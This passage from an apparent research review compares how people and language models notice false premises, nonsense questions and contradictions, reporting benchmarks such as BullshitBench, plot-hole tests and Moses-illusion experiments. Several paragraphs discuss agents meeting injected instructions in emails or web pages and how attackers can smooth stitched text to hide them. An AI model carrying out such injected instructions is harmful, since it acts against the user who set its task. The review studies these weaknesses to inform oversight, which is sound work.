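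Harsher ratings weren't necessarily better. People may have imagined settings in which a sentence would make sense, and the models could supply such settings when asked. Two people rated "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" as complete nonsense, but it became almost fully sensible once Llama described flashes of lightning that made the objects in a picture seem to run. The human raters also agreed with each other only weakly. Still, even small models readily call a sentence nonsense when asked to judge it, though they are much worse at catching nonsense when they are asked questions based on it.

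### False presuppositions

Linguists call a false premise a false presupposition. For *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) wrote 1,104 questions in German that each falsely presupposed that a politician had done something at another party's conference. One question was whether the audience had failed to applaud after Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat, spoke at the Christian Democrats' conference. Three models answered every question three times, and seven annotators sorted the answers.

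GPT-4o rejected the false claim in 84% of its answers and accepted it in 10%. Mistral 7B rejected it in 2% and accepted it in 92%. Llama 3 8B accepted it in 50%. The paper's text also gives Llama's rejection rate as 50%, but the results table, where the figures add up to 100%, gives it as 16%. Llama's remaining answers were too vague to classify.

The wording of the question mattered much less than the choice of model. GPT-4o was more likely to accept the claim after verbs such as "resent", which treat what follows as a fact. Llama's responses varied somewhat between plain questions, negated questions and questions with a word like "possibly".

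Sieker and colleagues chose blatant falsehoods and assumed, without testing it, that people would reject them. That assumption may be optimistic, since a party leader speaking at a party conference is the kind of plausible error that people missed in the Moses experiments.

False premises in everyday questions are usually less obvious than those in trick questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) tested five models on 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half the questions had a false presupposition. The researchers asked each model directly whether the premise was sound and scored how well its replies separated sound questions from faulty ones, with 0.5 being chance and 1 perfect. Four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67, while Qwen2.5-3B scored 0.43 because it called nearly every question sound. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average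 soundness rating of 0.93 and faulty ones 0.84. Asking directly about the premise had greatly helped GPT-3-davinci-003 with trick questions, but it was of little use here.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) reports both how often a model catches flawed questions and how often it wrongly rejects sound ones, the two rates needed to judge a reviewer. The study examines a small model that runs on the user's device. The model invented answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist, and declined to answer or corrected the premise in the other 31%. It wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 sound questions. Two other small models, a Gemma and a Llama, invented answers less often, by 43 and 56 percentage points respectively, so small size alone can't explain the first model's high rate of invented answers.

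### Unanswerable questions and the effect of reasoning

A question can also be impossible to answer because it leaves something out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks how much medicine to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good reply asks for the weight or at least points out that it is missing. The researchers count a reply as abstaining if it withholds a definite answer, expresses uncertainty or points out the fault in the question.

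AbstentionBench combines 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. Some have false premises, some have no known answer, and some depend on personal opinion or outdated facts. The researchers also created questions with missing information by deleting everything before the final question in ordinary maths and science problems. A small Llama model judged whether each reply abstained, and its verdicts matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

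The 20 models dated from 2024 and early 2025. Their performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models seldom abstained when they should have answered, so their main fault was answering too readily.

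Models that reason before answering may catch fewer faulty questions. These models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, and developers train them to do this mainly on problems with a clear solution. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models from which developers had made them. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and they did worse even on maths and science, the subjects they had trained on most.

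The researchers also varied how much one of these models, s1.1, could write before answering, from 512 to 4,096 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With a higher limit, it solved more of the answerable problems but abstained no more often on the faulty ones, and on one set it abstained less. Its reasoning sometimes included made-up facts in place of the missing information. In other cases, its reasoning included doubts that were missing from its final answer.

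OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on two sets of false-premise questions, though raising its reasoning effort had mixed effects. A general instruction describing when to abstain helped more reliably. In tests by Kirichenko and colleagues, it made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often, with no significant rise in needless abstentions.

### BullshitBench

Peter Gostev's BullshitBench tests newer models with questions that use real technical vocabulary and sound professional but have no meaningful answer. The project's page, *BullshitBench v2* (posted under Gostev's account name, petergpt), describes 100 questions, 40 on software and 15 each on finance, law, medicine and physics. Some rely on a plausible framework that doesn't exist, and others apply a real mechanism where it has no meaning.

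Each reply falls into one of three grades. In a "clear pushback", the model rejects the premise. In a "partial challenge", it raises a problem but still works with the premise, and in "accepted nonsense", it treats the question as valid. Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, score every reply from 0 to 2, and the final score is the average of the three.

Arena, a company that compares AI models, published results for 88 combinations of model and reasoning level. These are some of the scores it reported:

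| Model | Developer | Clear pushback |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 91% |
| Qwen 3.5 | Alibaba | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (several agents) | xAI | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 13% |
| Mistral Large | Mistral | 2% |

Earlier Claude models already led the field, but with much lower scores. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 43%, and according to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every developer accepted nonsense at least half the time until the third quarter of 2025. Google's scores have both risen and fallen, with a drop from 48% for Gemini 3 Pro to 37% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

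By May 2026 the project's page covered 156 combinations. It had just added the chat version of GPT-5.5, whose replies to 100 questions were graded as clear pushback in 34 cases, partial challenge in 39 and accepted nonsense in 27. GPT-5.4 scored higher on clear pushback, but that measure leaves out many of GPT-5.5's objections, since it objected at least partly to 73 of the questions.

Ashita Orbis, in *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique*, examined 8,000 of the benchmark's published replies. Under the grading rules, a reply scores zero if it treats the nonsense as a metaphor and then answers the question. In one case, Gemini 2.0 Flash remarked that "Fiduciary Intensity" was not a standard legal term, then built a scale for measuring it. All three judges gave it zero. Orbis found similar explicit remarks in about 6% of the replies with failing grades. The benchmark therefore slightly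 understates how often models detect nonsense, although a user who receives such a scale may still be misled. Orbis accepts that it is reasonable to grade what the user sees.

Using models as judges raises the question of favouritism, especially since one judge is a Claude. Ashita Orbis found that the Claude judge marked Claude's replies slightly lower than the other two judges did, while the GPT judge was noticeably generous to OpenAI's models. The judges were split on 30% of replies, which makes small differences between models unreliable but can't explain the gap between 91% and 48%.

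BullshitBench has no human baseline. The project's page doesn't give one, and Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the human score as not available. A fair baseline would need specialists, because someone with no legal training has little reason to doubt that "Fiduciary Intensity" is a real term. The benchmark also contains no sensible questions, so it measures how often models catch nonsense but not how often they wrongly object to a valid question.

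### Possible causes

Size explains little of the difference between models, and training seems to matter more. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT-3.5 was made by training GPT-3-davinci-003 further for conversation, so the two were probably about the same size. Yet ChatGPT-3.5 answered 74% of the trick questions correctly, compared with 18% for GPT-3-davinci-003. Arena found that larger models tended to do better on BullshitBench, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, scored far below Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion.

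Schneier and Raghavan blame training that favours answering over admitting ignorance. The best evidence on this comes from Kirichenko and colleagues, who tested copies of the Tülu 3 models released after each stage of training. Training on example conversations, and then on people's preferences between replies, generally made the models better at abstaining. This seems to conflict with the idea that training a model to please people always makes it more gullible. But on questions with missing information, abstention fell sharply after the training on example conversations. The researchers suspect that those examples included few such questions.

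In the last stage, Tülu's developers rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems, and the model got worse again at abstaining. If every practice problem has a solution, a model never earns a reward for saying that there isn't one. Arena found that reasoning often lowers scores on BullshitBench and offers a similar explanation, which is that a model that reasons more puts more effort into constructing an answer.

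Orbis attributes much of that drop to length and calls the drop an artefact of the grading rules, because the judges mark a reply down when the answer outweighs the objection. In 25 comparisons of the same model with less and more reasoning, more reasoning raised the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. It made Claude's replies a little shorter and other models' replies longer. But one of the critique's own examples suggests that extra reasoning can leave the user worse off regardless of length. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro told the user that the quantity in a legal question was zero. With it, the model began "This is a magnificent question" and went on to construct an answer.

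Training a model on conversations with one that pushes back doesn't seem to be enough to teach it to push back. Anthropic says that the developers of Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax trained on large numbers of conversations with Claude. Orbis found that these developers' models averaged 0.65 out of 2 on BullshitBench, almost the same as the 0.66 of models with no known link to Claude. The conversations may have contained few nonsensical questions, and so little pushback to learn from. Anthropic says it trains Claude to correct false premises even when the user won't welcome it. That fits Claude's high scores, but nobody outside the company can test which part of the training produced them.

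A wrong answer to a flawed question is weak evidence that a model failed to detect the flaw, because some models register the problem and still answer badly. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, found a signal inside models that distinguished impossible maths and coding questions from sound ones before the model wrote anything. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports something similar in reasoning models.

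### How far the second premise holds for single questions

The second premise is false as a general claim about single questions. When people and models answered the same trick questions in 2023, ChatGPT-4 was much harder to fool than people were. Some models do miss nearly everything, as Mistral 7B did with the German politicians, and people might well do better than those models. But nobody has tested people on the German questions or BullshitBench, so the size of any human advantage over weak models is unknown. Whether a reviewer is likely to notice more than the model depends on the model, and a user may not know how that model scores.

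All these questions came directly from the user, and most of the models had no task besides answering them. An agent usually encounters an injected instruction in an email or on a web page while working on another task. BullshitBench doesn't test vulnerability to prompt injection, although The Stack treats poor results on it as a reminder of that vulnerability. An injected instruction can make perfect sense, so a model that never accepts a nonsensical question might still carry it out.

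## Contradictions spread across a long text

An injected instruction is usually part of a longer text, such as an email thread, a report or a web page. The passage it contradicts, perhaps the user's request or an earlier statement by the same sender, may be several pages away, and a reader has to connect the two to notice the conflict. The Moses question is simpler because a reader can check it against a single remembered fact.

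Psychologists have mostly studied such contradictions in texts of a few paragraphs. Computer scientists have tested models on longer material, from fairy tales to book-length financial disclosures.

### The illusion of knowing

In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) gave 94 students three short texts each and told them to search for contradictions. The researchers first pointed out the contradictions in a practice text, then let the students work at their own pace with the whole text in view. Two of the three texts contained a contradiction, always between the last two sentences. For example, a passage on politics described voters' preferences as swinging often, then explained the reason for "this stability" in their opinions.

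After each text, the students rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion of knowing" when a student missed the contradiction but gave a rating of 3 or 4. Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. The contradictory words either referred back to something supposedly established ("this stability") or made a new point ("thus stabilizing political opinions").

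| Length of text | Contradictory words | Missed | Missed, but confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | Refer back | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | Make a new point | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | Refer back | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | Make a new point | 62% | 51% |

Students missed more contradictions in the longer texts, even though the conflicting sentences were still side by side. They also reported more contradictions in sound texts (30%, compared with 17% for single paragraphs), so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to object. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that the introductory paragraphs gave readers more ideas to connect with the last sentence, and not all of those ideas conflicted with it.

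They explain the effect of wording in a similar way. A phrase like "this stability" makes readers look back for a match, and they don't find one. Information presented as new gives them no reason to look back, so they add it to what they have already understood. In the French experiment, people missed "Moses" more often when the grammar presented it as background, which seems at odds with this explanation. But the error there conflicted with general knowledge, and there was no earlier text to look back at.

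Glenberg and colleagues had also run two pilot studies with a 1,600-word text on visual perception, in which a late passage contradicted something the earlier text implied. More than 90% of readers were confident they understood the late passage. In interviews after the second pilot, nobody said they had noticed the contradiction. However, only 63% and 47% of the readers in that pilot had felt sure of the two earlier passages they rated, so many did not understand the earlier text well enough to spot the conflict.

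### Slower reading without awareness

Other experiments measure how long people spend reading each sentence. *Individual differences in updating information during reading* (Steiner, 2011) describes the best-known example, from Albrecht and O'Brien (1993). Mary, a strict vegetarian for ten years, meets a friend at a restaurant. After they chat for a few sentences, Mary orders a cheeseburger and fries. People read that sentence more slowly than when the story had introduced Mary as a lover of junk food. The sentences just before the order don't conflict with it, so readers must have recalled the earlier description.

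The slowdown doesn't show that readers reasoned about the conflict. In a later version, the vegetarian diet was only a joke that Mary's friend had told at a party. Readers still slowed down at the cheeseburger, though less. Steiner attributes this to related memories returning automatically, whether or not they are still true.

Singer and colleagues (2023), in *Text validation*, tested whether readers become aware of such conflicts. In their first experiment, people slowed down at the inconsistent sentences, as expected. In the second, people who were asked to judge whether the sentences were consistent with the story overlooked almost half of the inconsistencies.

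Frick and Schüler (2026) found much the same in *Validation of illustrated texts*. Their 180 participants each read 20 stories of about 16 sentences and judged every sentence as it appeared. In one story, two men see people playing cards in a park, and later one of them wants to go back to the chess game. Participants caught 57% of the inconsistencies and wrongly flagged 4% to 5% of the matching sentences. Cards and chess are both games, and this kind of partial match may explain some of the misses. Adding a picture of the earlier scene didn't help. In two further experiments, people missed even more inconsistencies when the earlier fact appeared only in a picture.

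These participants only had to check each story for consistency and answer one simple question about its general content, and each story took a minute or two to read. A catch rate of 57% under those conditions counts against the first premise, that people notice when something does not fit.

### Terms that people don't read

Outside the laboratory, people often skip the text. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016), in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, invited 543 people to join a fictitious social network, NameDrop. Its terms of service allowed the company to share users' data with their employers and the US National Security Agency. Sovern, in *Students Agree to Give Up First Born Child to Join Social Network*, quotes another clause, in which users "agree to immediately assign their first-born child" to the company. Of the participants, 93% accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

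Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read at a normal speed. In that time they could have read about 200 of the roughly 4,000 words, so most probably never reached the clause about their first-born child. We can therefore infer little from the 98% about whether they would have noticed the clause if they had read it. They might well have, because the demand has nothing to do with joining a social network and fits as badly as "Nixon" does on the Ark.

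People who refused the terms spent 90 seconds longer on them than people who accepted. Reading may have led some of them to refuse, or cautious people may both read more and refuse more. Since 7% refused but only 2% noticed the clauses, most of those who refused must have had another reason.

In their later study, *Older Adults and 'The Biggest Lie on the Internet'* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch put a demand for a kidney or other "redundant organ" in the terms, and 83% of participants accepted them. Shorter terms might help people who don't read them, but would do less for people like Frick and Schüler's participants, who read every sentence and still missed the conflict.

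### How models and students did on plot holes

In *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, De Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025) had six open models rate the coherence of the story about Mary and 24 others like it on a scale from 1 to 7. Llama 3.1 70B did best, averaging 6.5 for the consistent versions and 4.6 for the contradictory ones, but for four of the models the gap was less than one point. The models were also more sensitive to events that broke the rules of a setting, such as wearing old jeans to a formal restaurant, than to characters who acted against their own description. Human readers show no such difference. The models may have relied more on general knowledge of restaurants than on the story's description of Mary.

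Ratings and reading times are hard to compare, however. *Finding Flawed Fictions* offers a more direct comparison, because people and models did the same task. Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, planted plot holes in old short stories, mostly by using language models to edit them. The method works as follows for an invented story about a ferryman:

1. A model divides the story into three acts and lists facts from the first, such as "The ferryman cannot swim". It keeps only facts of moderate importance, since changing a trivial one would make no difference and changing a central one would turn the story into nonsense.
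2. A model rewrites the story as if the fact were false. In the original, the ferryman falls into the river and a fisherman pulls him out. In the new version, he swims ashore.
3. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts. The ferryman now cannot swim in the first act but swims ashore in the third.
4. A model checks that the changed lines create a contradiction. At least three people then review the story, and it enters the test only if most of them agree.

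Sclar and colleagues call the result a continuity error and define it formally. If f is the story, F is the set of statements that are true in it, and φ is one of those statements, then φ is a continuity error when:

isTrue(f, F \ {φ}) ⟹ isTrue(f, ¬φ)

A statement φ is an error if the rest of the story implies that φ is false. Let φ be "The ferryman swam ashore", and let the rest of the story include the statement that he cannot swim. Readers know that someone who can't swim could not swim to safety. Together with this knowledge, the rest of the story implies that he did not swim ashore, so φ is an error. If the story had also mentioned a summer of swimming lessons, the other statements would no longer imply this, and there would be no error.

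The example also shows why comparing sentences two at a time isn't enough. "He cannot swim" and "He swam ashore" look contradictory until the reader takes the swimming lessons into account. A program that only compared pairs of sentences did little better than chance.

The finished test has 414 stories averaging 731 words, and half of them contain a planted error. The first score below is the share of stories a reader correctly classified as flawed or sound. For the second score, the reader also had to point to the error and the earlier passage it contradicts.

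| Reader | Flawed or sound | Error located too |
|---|---|---|
| English majors | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| o1, low reasoning effort | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Always answering "no error" | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The human scores come from nine undergraduate English majors, who judged 50 of the stories, with three answers per story. Because the sample is small, the near-tie with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only approximate.

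People and models also made different mistakes. The students found fewer of the errors than the best models did, but were more often right when they reported one. The students mostly overlooked details, while the models sometimes mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction, lost count of who was still alive, or objected to magic in a fairy tale.

### Longer texts and newer models

Sclar and colleagues also made 200 longer test stories of 1,200 to 4,000 words each. Almost every model scored close to chance on them. The best, o1, classified 61% of the stories correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 76% on the short stories to 56%. The researchers didn't test people on the longer stories, so these results don't show whether people would do better.

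Contradictions are much harder to find in longer texts. A story with n sentences has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of sentences that might conflict, so 50 sentences make 1,225 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Extra reasoning mostly didn't help. On the short stories, o1 did slightly worse at high effort than at low. At high effort, o3-mini wrote more than five times as much and classified more stories correctly, but it located fewer errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, improving from 66% to 73% when it could reason first. Sclar and colleagues often saw reasoning models keep pursuing a wrong suspicion.

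All these models date from 2024 and early 2025. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, later in 2025) tested newer ones on 375 professional documents, mainly financial and economic reports. Half of the documents were longer than 35,000 tokens, many times the length of the longer stories. Financial experts had planted an inconsistency in each, such as a total that didn't match the figures above it. GPT-5 found 64% of them. Models still did worse as documents got longer.

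This result isn't directly comparable with the plot-hole scores. Every document contained a planted error, and the models could list as many suspected errors as they liked. More than half of the errors were numerical, and checking a sum is a different skill from following a plot. Still, GPT-5 evidently found many conflicts in texts far longer than those on which earlier models had failed. Companies have released stronger models since, so the best current ones would probably score above 64%.

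Lovering and colleagues did not test human readers, but they also ran GPT-5 on 50 research papers in which they had planted no errors. It reported 196 inconsistencies, and the researchers judged 136 of them (69%) to be real errors that the papers' authors had missed. Authors know their own papers well and have good reason to check them. The evidence on long documents therefore gives little support to the second premise, that models notice less than people do.

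### Breaks in tone

A passage can also stand out because it sounds as if someone else wrote it. *Stitching random text fragments into long-form narratives* (Pham, Russell et al., 2025) describes stories, called Frankentexts, that models assembled mostly from fragments of unrelated books. Three annotators read 30 of these stories and on average judged 56% of them likely to be AI-written. Pangram, the best of three automatic detectors, flagged 33% as wholly or partly AI-written, and the other two flagged none. The annotators often pointed to abrupt changes of tone or awkward punctuation.

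This is only weak evidence for the value of human review. All 30 stories were stitched together, so we don't know how often the annotators would have raised false alarms. They may simply have been readier to suspect AI than Pangram, which its developers tune to avoid false accusations. The annotators also agreed with one another no more than chance would predict. They were judging who wrote a story, not whether it contained an instruction that didn't belong, and detectors may have improved since.

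The same annotators rated 71% of the stories as coherent. Even careful readers can evidently accept a text made of unrelated fragments if someone has smoothed the transitions between them, and an attacker can hide an injected instruction in the same way.

### Memory, attention and the task

People miss some contradictions because they forget what they read. Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, tested what readers remembered of short contradictory paragraphs. Readers who had missed the contradiction often recalled only one of the two statements, or neither. Others had explained the conflict away, apparently because they held too firmly to their overall interpretation or to what they already believed.

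But people also miss conflicts between things they remember. When Frick and Schüler tested memory at the end of their first experiment, participants chose the earlier fact, such as the card game, for about 80% of the contradictory stories. Even if participants had missed the contradiction every time they forgot the fact, forgetting would explain only about half of the misses. Some of the correct memory answers may have been lucky guesses, but Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, found a similar gap in children. They recalled the facts well and could draw the necessary inferences, yet even 12-year-olds accepted many essays with obvious inconsistencies. Glenberg's students had the text in front of them, so they seem to have missed contradictions more because they didn't compare the two sentences than because they forgot one.

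A model doesn't forget earlier passages the way human readers do, as long as the whole text fits into its input. It still has to find the two passages that conflict, which probably explains why the plot-hole scores fell sharply as the texts got longer.

People gave the terms of service little attention because they wanted to join the network and saw the terms as a nuisance. A reviewer who wants an agent to finish its work is in a similar position, and a better memory would not help with text the reviewer has skipped.

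How humans and models compare also depends on the task. The models in the plot-hole and document tests were told to look for errors. An agent booking a flight is not, so it may overlook conflicts that the same model would find if asked. Human reviewers may have an easier job than the people in these experiments because they can check a proposed action against their own request, but they can't spot a conflict in injected text they can't see.

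## Registering a conflict and reporting it

Most of the tests described so far recorded only what people and models said or chose. Someone who answers "two" to the Moses question may still have felt some doubt, and a model that carries out a contradictory instruction may be able to point out the contradiction when asked.

A person or model registers an anomaly by responding to it differently than to a matching text without one, even if they don't report it. The difference may be lower confidence, slower reading, a change in brain activity or, in a model, a change in internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). To test whether people register anomalies they don't report, researchers can take only the cases in which people answered as if nothing were wrong and compare them with answers to the version without the anomaly.

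To register an error, a reader must compare the question with what they know. Someone who knows that Noah built the Ark but never makes this comparison has not registered the error. Registering doesn't require conscious noticing, because a response can be too faint for the person to be aware of it.

A reviewer who approves a bad payment despite a slight doubt might report that doubt if asked the right question. But if the reviewer never registered a conflict, there is no doubt to report, and they would have to check the payment again from the start.

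### Doubt behind wrong answers

Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys looked for this kind of doubt in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*. In the first of three experiments, 100 Americans answered 20 trivia questions online, half of which contained an impostor word. The researchers told them that some questions were impossible and gave as an example a question about the name of Barack Obama's oldest son (Obama has only daughters). For each question, participants could choose the usual answer, a plainly wrong one, "This question can't be answered in this form" or "Don't know".

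Participants answered each question twice. The first time, they had five seconds and had to remember the positions of four crosses in a grid, which left little capacity for careful thought. The second time, they had no time limit and nothing to remember. After each answer, they rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. The researchers left out the 18% of trials in which participants missed the deadline or forgot the crosses.

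Participants caught 20.4% of the faulty questions at first and 35.9% after taking their time. They were wrong both times on 62.9% of the faulty questions, right both times on 19.2%, and changed from wrong to right on 16.7% and from right to wrong on 1.2%. Catching an error didn't always require reflection. Of the errors a participant caught in the end, they had already caught an average of 46% in the first five seconds. A second experiment shortened the deadline to four seconds and made the memory task harder. The first catch rate fell to 13.3%, but the final rate hardly changed, at 34.4%.

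The confidence ratings suggest that some people who missed an error had still registered it. In the first experiment, participants' confidence averaged 72.1% for hurried wrong answers to faulty questions and 90.3% for hurried correct answers to sound ones. In the second experiment, the averages were 70.7% and 87%.

Part of this gap may arise because about 14% of the wrong answers in the first experiment were "Don't know" or the plainly wrong option, which people were probably unsure of for ordinary reasons. If their confidence in those answers was about 40%, as it was for wrong answers to sound questions, their confidence in answers like "two" averaged about 77%. That is still well below 90%, and Beucler and colleagues found much the same pattern when they left out the "Don't know" answers.

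Participants also doubted their first answers most when they later changed their minds. On faulty questions they got wrong both times, their confidence in their first answers dropped much less. In the first experiment, this drop was no longer statistically significant when "Don't know" answers were excluded (p = 0.07), but in the second it remained significant. The evidence that people register errors they never report is therefore weaker than the overall gap suggests. The researchers also say that lower confidence does not necessarily mean people consciously detected the error.

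Their third experiment varied how closely the impostor resembled the right word. About half of the 200 participants saw strong impostors, such as Moses for Noah, and the rest saw weaker ones, such as Goliath. Each person answered one set of questions in a hurry and a different set after being told to think as deeply as possible.

| Impostor | Caught in a hurry | Caught with unlimited time | Confidence in hurried wrong answers |
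|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 13.5% | 30.1% | 74.3% |
| Weak | 28.9% | 47.2% | 73.4% |

Weaker impostors were easier to catch, as in earlier research, but people who missed them were no less confident than people who missed strong ones. This is some evidence against the idea that a poorer fit creates more doubt even when people miss the impostor. When the researchers compared individual questions instead, people tended to be more confident in their wrong answers to harder questions. However, this result was not significant in the second experiment and depended on the "Don't know" answers in the third.

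### Eye movements and brain activity

If missed anomalies register at all, they might also affect how people read. Bohan (2007), in *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, studied errors such as the one in "Can a man marry his widow's sister?" Nearly 90% of people answered yes, although a man who has a widow is dead. In one experiment, he tracked people's eye movements while they read short passages for comprehension. Readers reported 49.7% of the anomalies, so he could compare similar numbers of caught and missed ones.

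| Measure | Anomaly reported | Anomaly missed | No anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time on the critical words | 718 ms | 443 ms | 558 ms |
| Returned to the words just before them | 63% | 40% | 46% |
| Looked back on first reading the words just after them | 42% | 27% | 21% |

Readers who reported an anomaly slowed down and went back over the sentence, while those who missed it showed no reliable sign of disruption. If anything, readers who missed an anomaly read a little faster than usual, and their first glance at the words just before it was shorter than in passages without one (237 ms versus 265 ms). They may have been reading less carefully before they reached the anomaly. Bohan and Sanford (2008), in *Semantic anomalies at the borderline of consciousness*, likewise concluded that anomalies disrupted eye movements only when readers also reported them.

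Bohan calculated that if missed anomalies had disrupted reading as much as reported ones did, his experiment would have had about a 95% chance of detecting the strongest effects. A large hidden reaction is therefore unlikely, but the experiment could have been too small or imprecise to detect a faint one. Across all his experiments, he found some weak signs that people processed missed anomalies unconsciously, which he thought needed replication.

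Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, also found signs in readers' eye movements that they detected anomalies as they read. One sentence described Amanda as "bouncing all over" because she had taken too many tranquillizing sedatives. Readers often failed to report such errors. But these eye-movement signs could come from the readers who did report the errors, so the signs alone don't show that anyone registered an error without reporting it.

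Brain recordings can detect reactions that do not show in eye movements. Electrodes on the scalp measure tiny changes in voltage after each word, and researchers average these over many sentences. A word that makes no sense in its sentence usually produces a more negative voltage after about 400 milliseconds than a word that fits. This difference is called the N400 effect.

In *Testing the limits of the semantic illusion phenomenon*, Nieuwland and Van Berkum (2005) played people stories in which an object suddenly replaced a central character, such as a suitcase in place of a tourist. They expected a large N400 effect but found none, and instead saw a positive voltage from about 500 to 600 milliseconds after the word. They concluded that listeners had briefly accepted the suitcase and then noticed the problem. This is evidence that people can be slow to notice an anomaly, not that they register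 one without ever noticing it.

In *Anomalies at the Borderline of Awareness*, Sanford, Leuthold and colleagues (2011) recorded brain activity as people processed hard-to-spot errors, like the question about burying the survivors of an air crash. They found no evidence that people unconsciously detected the errors they missed. Hard-to-spot errors did not produce the N400 effect that obvious ones did. The researchers suggest that people who miss such an error don't use the part of the word's meaning that would expose it.

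The meaning of a missing N400 effect is open to dispute. In a German version of the experiment, Tune, Schlesewsky and colleagues (2014, *Cross-linguistic variation in the neurophysiological response to semantic processing*) found that hard-to-spot errors did produce the effect when people caught them, and that the effect distinguished caught errors from missed ones. According to a view described in *A time and place for language comprehension*, the N400 reflects how easily people retrieve a word's meaning from memory, not whether the word makes sense in the sentence. "Survivors" comes to mind easily after "air crash", so on this view a reader could register the error without producing an N400 effect.

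Brain recordings can reveal errors that people don't consciously detect, at least in grammar. In *The Human Brain Processes Syntax in the Absence of Conscious Awareness*, Batterink and Neville distracted people with another task and found that grammatical errors produced an early brain response even when people weren't aware of them. The experiments on meaning have found no equally clear response.

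The confidence ratings and the recordings may conflict because the studies grouped people differently. Bohan's readers could mention any suspicion they had, so half-noticed errors counted as reported. Someone with the same suspicion in the trivia experiment had to choose one of four answers within five seconds, and might well have chosen "two" and then given a lower confidence rating. If so, the people who felt doubt were mostly those close to reporting the error, and many others who miss an anomaly don't register it at all.

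### Sensitivity and willingness to object

Someone can keep quiet about an anomaly because it barely registers or because they need a lot of evidence before objecting. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that every question causes some unease, and that the amount varies from question to question but is higher on average for faulty ones. A person objects when the unease passes a threshold. If it rises but stays below the threshold, the person has registered the anomaly without reporting it.

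The theory uses the catch rate H and the false-alarm rate F to calculate two quantities:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal (bell-shaped) curve, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how much more unease faulty questions cause than sound ones, on average, and it is 0 for someone who can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. It is 0 halfway between the two averages, positive when a person is reluctant to object, and negative when a person objects readily.

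In the first trivia experiment, H was 0.359 after unlimited time. Participants answered 92% of the sound questions correctly, so they can have wrongly rejected at most 8% of them, and F was no more than 0.08. The calculation runs as follows:

1. z(0.359) is about −0.36, and z(0.08) is about −1.41.
2. d′ is at least −0.36 + 1.41, or about 1.0.
3. c is at least −½(−0.36 − 1.41), or about 0.9.

Both d′ and c are minimums because some of the 8% were ordinary wrong answers or "Don't know" responses. If only 2% were real false alarms, d′ would be about 1.7 and c about 1.2.

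Participants could therefore tell faulty questions from sound ones to some extent but were reluctant to object, even though the researchers had warned them that some questions were impossible. With a d′ of 1.0 and a threshold at the halfway point, they would have caught about 70% of the faulty questions instead of 36%, but they would also have rejected about 30% of the sound ones. A reviewer who objected that often would turn down a lot of legitimate work.

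These figures come from pooled averages and may not describe any actual participant. Catch rates differed widely between people, and 21 of the 100 participants caught none of the faulty questions in the analysis, even with unlimited time. Some questions were also much harder than others. Because z is nonlinear, the d′ of an average catch rate is not the same as the average of everyone's d′. A proper estimate would start from each person's catch and false-alarm rates.

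### Models that can find a conflict but don't mention it

Models find far more conflicts when asked to look for them than they mention during a task. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by taking 100 detailed writing instructions and adding requirements that contradicted the existing ones. One instruction asked for an email of exactly five sentences and later for at least ten. GPT-4o drafted the conflicts, and human annotators corrected them and rewrote any that were ambiguous.

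The researchers began by asking 18 models whether each instruction contained a conflict. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of real conflicts that a model caught (R) with the share of its warnings that were right (P):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

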